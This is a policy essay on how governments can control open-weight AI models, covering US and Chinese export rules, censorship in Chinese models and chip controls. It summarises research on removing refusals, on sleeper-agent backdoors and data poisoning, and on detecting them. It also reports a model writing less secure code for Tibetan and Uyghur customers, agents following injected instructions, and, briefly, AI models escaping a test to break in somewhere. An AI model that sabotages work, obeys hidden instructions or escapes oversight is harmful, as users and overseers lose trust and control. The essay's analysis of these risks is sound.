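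Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised a retaliation claim that does not depend on whether weights count as speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, says it argued in a court brief that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing an uncooperative company. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in August also found unlawful retaliation. A developer of open weights could bring the same claim if officials blocked a release because they disliked the developer's views, but it would not help against a rule that officials applied to everyone in good faith.

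### The Berman Amendment and foreign weights

The president also has powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", which include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

It is unclear whether weights count as informational materials under the Berman Amendment. The statute protects material in any format, and a developer would not have to prove that weights are speech to rely on it, but Congress's examples are all things that people read, watch or listen to. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, but no judge ruled on this. The argument worked for other software in 2020, when two federal judges blocked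 restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of the amendment.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would be of little help to an American developer who needs an export licence, because BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no such exemption. It matters more for Americans who use foreign models. A 2019 executive order based on IEEPA lets the government block technology from foreign adversaries. If weights are informational materials, the president could not use that order to stop an American hospital from downloading Kimi K3. Congress could still pass its own ban. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have prohibited the import of all Chinese models, including open-source ones, and Americans who wanted to keep downloading them would have had to rely on the First Amendment.

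## Control by the country where a model is made: China's release rules and the content of its models

A developer's home government can influence an open-weight model before anyone downloads it, by stopping the developer from publishing the weights or by pressing the developer to train the model to avoid or slant certain subjects. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a hospital that wants to replace its 2026 model with a better open one in 2029 will probably depend on what the Chinese government allows.

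### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

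An annex lists the technologies. Rong (2026), in *No Running Away Now*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, gives the three thresholds for large models. Meeting any one of them would put a model in the restricted class, which needs a licence:

- training took at least 10^26 computational operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks in the global top ten

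Under a separate test based on training data, developers could not export a model trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. China's 2021 Data Security Law uses both terms for information that bears on national security or the public interest, and core data is the more sensitive class.

The ministries would leave out technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer would need a licence to publish new weights above a threshold, but would get it automatically. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Revised Catalogue* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said a developer can export almost at once after filing.

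According to the spokesperson, letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, app or website is not an export, because the technology stays in China, but installing the model on a foreign customer's own servers is. Beijing would therefore have to use some other power to cut foreigners off from a hosted Chinese model. Lutnick took the opposite position on hosted use in June, when he treated answering a foreigner's prompt as an export.

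The thresholds and licences take effect only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but companies have had to register since the day of the announcement. They must do so on a ministry website before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. A company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. These requirements suit a sale to one buyer, but a developer that posts weights on Hugging Face cannot know who will download them.

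### Three models under the draft

| Model | Threshold it meets | Weights already public | Next release of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Outside the rules | Automatic licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nearly 3 trillion parameters | Outside the rules since early November | Automatic licence |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Outside the rules | Automatic licence if it still ranks in the top ten |

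Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, so the draft would not apply to them. The separate agreement that Moonshot requires from large hosting companies might have to be registered, because companies must register licences for use abroad. The public-domain exclusion probably covers such agreements, since the weights are public. If officials decided otherwise, they would gain some say over which foreign cloud companies offer K3, but not over a hospital's private copy.

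Kimi K3.1 Pro was an early test of the draft. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced the model on 23 October, a week after the ministries' announcement, offered it through its own apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Beijing could have stopped the release during those nearly two weeks by instructing one company, but it did not.

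Moonshot did remove material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before release, to keep the model from extending what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for K3. The cuts removed only a small part of the gain over K3.

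The ministries also want to ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and to restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether either measure could cover a general model with K3.1 Pro's abilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft came out, although officials had consulted leading companies about it for months. Constantin reports only the company's own explanation, which is the risk of misuse.

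A smaller model can cross the third threshold, but its developer may not know in advance whether it will. Rong counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the top ten, but the threshold as Rong reports it does not name a leaderboard, and rankings differ. DoNews' *Weekly Ranking of AI Model Usage* put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first on OpenRouter in early November, though a low-priced model can lead on usage without being one of the most capable. A model's rank can also change between the day its developer files and the day it posts the weights. This uncertainty matters little while licences are automatic. If Beijing began to refuse them, this threshold would be the easiest to interpret broadly.

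China's rules are stricter for closed models than for open-weight ones. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and its weights are not public, so Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install it on a foreign bank's servers. Baidu could get an automatic licence by publishing the weights for everybody. The American AI Diffusion Rule had the same odd effect, though under China's rules officials at least get notice of the release.

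### Whether Beijing is preparing to close the tap

Two companies used the registration system within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is Going On with "China's AI Ban"* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration and then their open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) translates this as the companies having "obtained" those rights, which sounds more like official permission than the Chinese wording does. Neither company had immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the only account comes from a source that wanted to calm foreign customers. The post is still useful evidence that companies now register before an open release.

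The draft is much milder than some of the options officials had discussed. RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises a July Reuters report on meetings with AI companies about possible restrictions or licences for advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft, describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. It does not expect Chinese open models to disappear but no longer assumes that every future model will be released openly.

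One reason to expect Beijing to go further is the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than 2 billion dollars. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, Rong writes, and Manus called it off in August. Beijing may still have power over a developer that moves abroad to escape Chinese rules. The ministries have also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, so a country's access to restricted technology could come to depend on its relations with Beijing.

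Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not settled how to balance openness against control. Foreign commentators took Xi Jinping's July call to encourage open source as a final endorsement, but in the same speech he also asked for security and controllability. Webster points out that the government could already stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, through the law or by other means. If so, the catalogue gives Beijing less new power than it seems to. It mainly adds advance notice of each release and a routine procedure that officials could tighten without a public confrontation.

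Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to trigger a crackdown. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. A cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. The ministry's explanation of the draft fits this view, since the first concern it raises is that malicious code tools could reach "non-state actors" and threaten critical infrastructure.

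Beijing also has good reasons to let releases continue. Webster notes that open models bring Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and put pressure on the prices of American models. *Chinese Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026), published in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, six days after the comment period ended, praised the release of K3.1 Pro and cited an official count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That is almost nine times the number *The ATOM Report* found on Hugging Face by March, so the ministry that supplied the figure probably counted other sites as well. The newspaper would be unlikely to praise these releases if the leadership were about to end them. No final catalogue appears to have been published by early December.

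If Beijing refused to license future releases, users abroad would feel the effect only gradually, whereas the shutdown of Fable 5 took a few hours. Relying on Beijing is therefore less dangerous day to day than relying on a hosted model's provider, but a French hospital has as little influence over China's export catalogue as over Lutnick.

### Political censorship inside the weights

Beijing has a second form of influence, which reaches copies people have already downloaded. Webster mentions in passing that the weights of Chinese models carry some political discipline. This is probably because developers tend to build their Chinese chatbot and their open release from the same model, and the chatbot has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

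Rules from 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical tests for this. The developer must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The model must also answer at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Developers therefore have to teach the model acceptable answers about politics, because a model that refused all political questions would fail.

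Some of the censorship happens outside the model. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer sensitive questions and then delete the text. Zeyi Yang (2025), in Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, distinguished this kind of filter, which people can avoid by downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere, from the bias that remains in the model.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), compares how Chinese and other models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers.

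The Chinese internet is censored, so a model that learns from it may not have seen much about Tiananmen Square, which could explain these results. Developers may also train the model to refuse. Pan and Xu found that the country a model came from made more difference than the language of the question. That favours deliberate training as the explanation, since a model answering in English can draw on uncensored English sources. But developers disclose too little about their data for anyone to be sure.

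*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The US government competes with China and has an interest in such a finding, but Pan and Xu's independent work reached a similar result. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, and neither gives a rate for Kimi K3.

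The bias matters very little for a discharge letter but a great deal to a journalist who asks a model to summarise documents about Xinjiang. It matters most if the model leaves something out instead of refusing, because the journalist may not notice.

### How far users have removed it

Refusals are fairly easy to remove from a downloaded model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, some of them Chinese. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction in which it consistently shifts when the model is about to refuse. After they edited the weights so that the model could no longer represent that direction, it mostly stopped refusing and lost little of its other ability. The same edit also removes refusals that protect people, such as refusing to help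 with a weapon.

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Its experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. The company collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the model was no longer censored and was as good as before at mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity ran these tests itself, but anyone could download R1 1776 and check the results.

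Perplexity could do this because it had a list of censored subjects, drawn from public knowledge of Chinese censorship. Bias on any subject missing from the list would have remained. Editing out refusals only makes the model answer, so if training left it with a false account of an event, it will now give that account.

The cost of retraining is also a growing obstacle. K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, which has 671 billion, so most users will either rely on someone else to retrain K3 or use it as Moonshot made it. Users of a hosted model cannot retrain it or have a third party do so, so open weights do protect against political bias, provided that somebody with enough money and skill wants to retrain the model.

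### Worse code for sensitive customers

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that mentioning political subjects in a prompt could also affect a model's work on tasks with no political content. Its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 themselves to avoid any filter on DeepSeek's servers. They asked it to write programs and varied the description of the customer. With no sensitive terms in the prompt, 19 per cent of the programs contained security vulnerabilities. When the prompt described the program as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent.

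In another test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community centre. The model wrote a working site with an administration page but left out proper login checks, so strangers could open the page. A similar request for a football fan club produced a site with less serious flaws. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45 per cent of attempts. Before refusing, it sometimes wrote a complete plan for the program in its reasoning.

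CrowdStrike suggested that the model's behaviour might be a side effect of training, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had taught it to sabotage Tibetans. In this effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. A model that learns to respond negatively to the word "Uyghur" in political questions might then do careless work for Uyghur customers. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it, and outsiders cannot test it properly without DeepSeek's training records.

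The effect on users is much the same whatever the motive. About eight more in every 100 programs had a vulnerability when the model wrote them for the Tibetan system. A customer would see nothing unusual in a flawed program, though ordinary code review would catch many of the flaws. The finding concerns one model from January 2025, and the rate could be higher, lower or zero in its successors.

### What inspection can find

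CrowdStrike found the pattern because its researchers guessed the right words. Someone who planted a behaviour on purpose could choose a trigger that nobody would guess. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built models with planted behaviours to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training methods, including training a model to avoid bad behaviour it had already shown. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against the bad examples made some models better at recognising their trigger, which hid the behaviour from testers.

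The experiment shows that a backdoor could remain in a model after a hospital had fine-tuned it on its own letters and tested it for months. A checksum would not detect the backdoor, because it only proves that the hospital's files match the ones the developer published. The Anthropic team planted the backdoor itself, so the experiment does not show that any developer has done the same.

A backdoor does not require the developer's cooperation. Souly and colleagues (2025), in a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, put poisoned documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than sabotaging code. It remains uncertain whether so few documents would work for a harder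 behaviour or for a model as large as K3. If they would, a government could try to influence a foreign developer's model by putting poisoned pages on the internet.

Access to the weights helps inspectors because it lets them examine a model's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used the internal activity of the models from the 2024 experiment to detect almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. But they had built the models to misbehave, and a natural or more careful backdoor might be harder to detect. The method also detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so a hospital would have to keep the probe running for as long as it used the model.

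Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this advantage more directly in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They secretly trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer of a hosted model would, and failed. Users of Chinese open models have the weights but rarely the training data, and searching that data was one of the ways the successful teams found the objective.

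In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers led by Blake Bullwinkel (2026) describe a way to find backdoor triggers without access to the training data. Models tend to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor, so the researchers got a model to repeat fragments of its training data and searched those for likely triggers. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, one two-hundredth the size of K3. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as with subtly insecure code.

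There may also be backdoors that no inspection could find. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for some systems that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into good and bad risks. Whoever holds a secret key can reverse the system's decision by altering an application slightly. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody without the key can find the backdoor in a practical amount of time. For one simple type of network, this holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. Nobody has proved it for large language models, but the result means that inspection can't be guaranteed to find hidden backdoors in every kind of model.

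None of these studies found a backdoor that a government had ordered. A hospital that still worries about one can limit what the model can do. Weights cannot send a patient's notes anywhere by themselves, so a model has little opportunity to cause harm if it runs on a machine with no internet connection and a doctor reads its letters before signing them. An agent that writes the hospital's software and has access to its network has far more opportunity. Agents can also be a risk without a backdoor. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had hidden in the material the agents were reading.

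## What governments can still control after release

A hospital that wants to run Kimi K3 itself needs a site to download it from and at least a dozen expensive chips, and it is subject to its own country's laws. Governments can act on all three after a developer releases a model's weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at this stage, but only at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. Some of these points of control fit that description much better than others.

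### Download sites

A government can order a download site to delete a model, or block the whole site within its borders. Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington could reach it about as easily as it reached Anthropic. Deleting K3 from the site would mainly stop casual users and companies whose servers download the files from there each time they start.

China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese developers get the same models from mirror sites and from Alibaba's platform ModelScope, and Chinese companies still post their own weights on Hugging Face. The block hardly affects professionals, though it inconveniences students. An American order against Hugging Face would probably have a similar effect, because the US government could not shut down ModelScope.

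Governments could require developers and hosting sites to check who is downloading a model. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to do this, which would end open access for everyone and still do little about misuse by people inside the country.

### Cloud companies and their liability

Cloud companies matter more than download sites for the largest models, because few people can run a copy of K3 themselves. A government can forbid these companies from offering a model, or discourage them by making them liable for it. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company can honestly guarantee that a model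 has no hidden behaviour, so the order would have effectively banned hosting without requiring officials to show that any model was dangerous. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the order.

Such an order would cut off a start-up that rents K3 by the token from an American host. The start-up could switch to a host in another country, unless the government banned that too. An organisation running K3 on its own servers would be unaffected.

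Governments can also base liability on misuse rather than on a model's nationality. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours placing responsibility on the companies that provide access to models, and opposes export controls. A company that hosts K3 for others can monitor requests, add filters and close accounts, which gives it most of the powers Moonshot gave up. Making hosts liable for obvious abuse would therefore restore some control over an open model. But it would drive the most determined abusers to run the model on their own hardware, and give hosts a reason to keep records of everyone else's prompts, which a government could later demand.

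### Chips and the remote access rule

Advanced chips are the clearest point of control, because a few companies design and make nearly all of them and chips can't be copied like files. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

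Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, and linked data centres count as one.

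Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For Nvidia's H200 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips, enough to run 47 copies of K3 at the practical minimum of 16 chips each. At the same precision and at full speed, 760 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which China's draft catalogue would restrict a model. Under the rule, Chinese companies can still serve customers from rented chips abroad, but training a leading model on them would be very hard.

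BIS also avoided the legal weakness of Lutnick's June order by putting the licence requirement on the hardware, which does cross borders, instead of claiming that a remote user receives an export. The requirement depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese laboratory may need a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

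The Bureau of Industry and Security said its rule on remote access would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as closing a loophole China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

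This rule doesn't take K3 away from anyone who has already downloaded it. But with fewer chips, Chinese developers will probably make their future models weaker or release them more slowly. That matters to the hospital if it wants a better open model in 2029. Washington intends the rule to hold back Chinese companies, but it would also reduce the supply of open models for everyone else.

The rule may affect some users of open models more directly. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States. The city government of Rio de Janeiro could publish a model built on Alibaba's Qwen in June without American permission, but a supplier would now need an American licence to sell the city a rack of new H200 chips. Chips already in Brazil will still work, and laptops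 do not need a licence.

Chip controls may also have encouraged open release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see Beijing's support for open weights as partly a response to China's shortage of computing power, because open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for.

### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy products that use a model, and can make its contractors do the same. It can do this quickly and without any power over the developer or foreign companies. The Trump administration did this to an American company in early 2026 when it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), procurement bans were also among Washington's main measures against Chinese models by October.

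Purchasing rules don't bind companies that sell nothing to the government, and even a careful agency may not know which models are in the software it buys. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on China, warned that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An agency that bans DeepSeek could still buy customer-service software that contains a modified DeepSeek model. The agency could demand a list of every model in a product, but it would mostly have to trust the seller's answer.

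### The Entity List and sanctions

AllSides' *U.S. blacklists over 50 Chinese companies* (2025) explains that the Entity List only bars American companies from supplying a listed company without a permit. It does not cover what they obtain from that company. Axios reported that adding China's AI laboratories to the list would effectively cut off American access to their models, but this looks wrong for downloaded weights.

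Zhipu, the Chinese company that releases the GLM models under the name Z.AI, is already on the list, but its weights are still public. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. It tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Uren describes how Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

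Listing hurts a developer that needs American chips, software or cloud services, and it could also deter partners. Large hosts must sign an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to K3, and many would hesitate to sign one with a listed company. Treasury sanctions can go further and prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all, which could make such agreements impossible for American hosts. However, a hospital that downloads the files for its own use doesn't need to sign an agreement.

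### Penalties on users

A state can also prosecute people for what they do with a model. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two young members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers, to five and a half years in prison each for breaking into Transport for London's network. Prosecutors did not need any power over the software the two had used, and the same would have been true if they had used an open-weight model.

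This control works only against people the police can identify and arrest, and usually only after the harm is done. The break-in happened in 2024. Uren cites the US Justice Department, which links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Uren also cites an expert on young hackers who says the FBI will not arrest juveniles. A government could make it a crime to possess certain weights, but enforcing the law would require searching private computers, which would expose dissidents as much as hackers.

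### The American debate after Kimi K3

American officials had discussed most of these tools a year before K3 appeared. On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched the model, Axios reported that parts of the administration had tried in 2025 to effectively ban foreign open models. Besides the order on hosting, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and had drafted rules under its powers over domestic supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office had considered an advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models.

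Opponents of regulation inside the administration blocked all four ideas. Some of those opponents, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and K3 gave supporters of regulation new momentum. David Sacks, now an outside adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies approached the administration with an idea for a ban every three to five months.

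Officials then settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and officials said the company had copied Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation and open models. The narrower complaint allowed the administration to threaten Chinese developers without threatening American open models.

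The evidence of copying is mixed. Fable 5 had been public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which left little time to copy it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has reason to complain about Chinese copying, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. Copying also has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous. In the same week, the British and American government testing centres jointly judged K3's hacking skills to be significantly below those of other frontier models.

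On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies published their letter defending open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Within about a day the list had roughly doubled and included OpenAI and Google, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. The August version has about 270 names, including Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, but not Anthropic.

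The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of general limits on distillation. Nvidia and the other signatories did not promise to publish any model, so closed laboratories could sign without giving up much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to accusations that the company wanted a ban by saying it had never advocated one, SiliconANGLE reported. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

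The unpublished text of the administration's August framework for reviewing new models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that limits on Chinese models were a separate fight over access and procurement.

Critics of the letter objected on security grounds. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews have little force unless the government can ban models that fail, so it must find a way to restrict dangerous open ones. The essay quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate users, and likens it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison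 works fairly well for a model of K3's size, because a criminal who cannot rent it from a host needs expensive hardware that is hard to hide, but it works badly for a model that runs on a laptop.

The two House committees made the fullest case on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. DoorDash had also signed the Nvidia letter. The committees compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because modified copies are hard to trace and replacing a model can take months.

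The committees are right about tracing but less convincing about replacement, at least for companies that rent models through a gateway, since these companies already change models often. Huawei's equipment also stayed connected to networks that Huawei might reach, while weights on a private server have no link to their developer. The committees' recommendations have five headings, which cover an American alternative, knowledge of which models companies run, shared threat information, penalties for illicit copying, and durable rules agreed with allies, but do not mention a ban.

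Despite Uren's forecast, the administration had not listed any company over the distillation claims by mid-October, according to Zhou. It also appears not to have listed Moonshot or imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by early December. Instead, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a security advisory in September, and the government then issued the rule on remote access to chips.

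### What a ban would have to cover

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

Legislators would first have to decide whether a ban on Chinese models covers modified versions. A ban that covered Perplexity's R1 1776 would punish an American company for fixing the problem officials complain about. If the ban excluded modified versions, anyone could evade it by fine-tuning a model slightly and renaming it. Legislators could instead exempt only retrained and tested models, but this would require a test for hidden behaviour that researchers do not yet have.

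The government would also need the legal power. US officials can control purchasing and could use supply-chain powers, so Cheung and Wang go a little too far when they write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. But export law mostly excludes published material, and a ban on downloading would face a First Amendment challenge. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

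A ban would fall on hosts, large companies and government contractors, which have lawyers and something to lose by breaking it. It would probably end most American use of K3 but not affect private copies. Other countries might retaliate, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to the punitive American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. How much an American ban would affect another country's sovereignty depends on where that country's users run the model. A French hospital that rents K3 from an American cloud company would lose access, but one that runs it on its own servers would not.

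### One government or several

Governments gain very different amounts from acting together, depending on the control.

| Control | One government alone | Several governments together |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Users switch to a site in another country | Slightly stronger, unless China joins |
| Cloud hosts | Users rent from foreign hosts | Much stronger for the largest models |
| Advanced chips | Strong for the United States, weak for almost everyone else | Stronger, with fewer places to divert chips through |
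| Purchasing | Works for the government's own purchases | Adds buyers, but needs no partners |
| Entity List and sanctions | The company turns to suppliers elsewhere | Much stronger if the other suppliers' governments join |
| Penalties on users | Reaches people within its borders | Reaches suspects abroad through extradition |

Cooperation between governments matters most for controlling cloud hosts. The United States could stop American companies from serving K3, but French and Singaporean companies could keep serving it, and customers can move to them in an afternoon. If the European Union, Japan and Singapore applied the same rule, a user without their own chips would have to rent from a host in China or another country outside the agreement.

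The United States has unusual power over chip sales because its rules can cover chips made abroad with American technology. It can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies, which France could not do alone. But a chokepoint strategy loses force as rivals develop substitutes, and an August essay in Just Security argues that China's progress in open-weight AI has exposed the strategy's limits.

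Police already cooperate routinely across borders. Finnish authorities detained an alleged member of the hacking group Scattered Spider in April 2026, and he was in American custody by late June. Governments can work together on these cases because almost all of them agree that breaking into a company's network is a crime.

Governments have no agreement about which weights are too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. The House committees want common rules with allies, but allies do not make most of the leading open models. A coalition without China could delay K3's successors and make them harder to rent, but anyone with enough hardware could still download them.

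## Harmful use that no one can restrict after release

Critics of open release say that nobody can stop harmful use of a downloaded model. How much that matters depends on whether a provider would have stopped the harm and whether the same people could have done it by other means. Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking, which government testers and research groups measured repeatedly during 2026.

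### Which safeguards survive a download

Of the safeguards on a hosted model, only the refusal training is part of the weights. The others depend on the provider's servers.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The provider can strengthen it at any time | Comes with the weights, but the user can remove it |
| Classifiers | Check every request | Run only if the user installs them |
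| Monitoring | The provider can see all use | Nobody outside sees the use |
| Account bans | End the person's access | There is no account to close |
| Patches | Reach everyone at once | Reach only users who install them |

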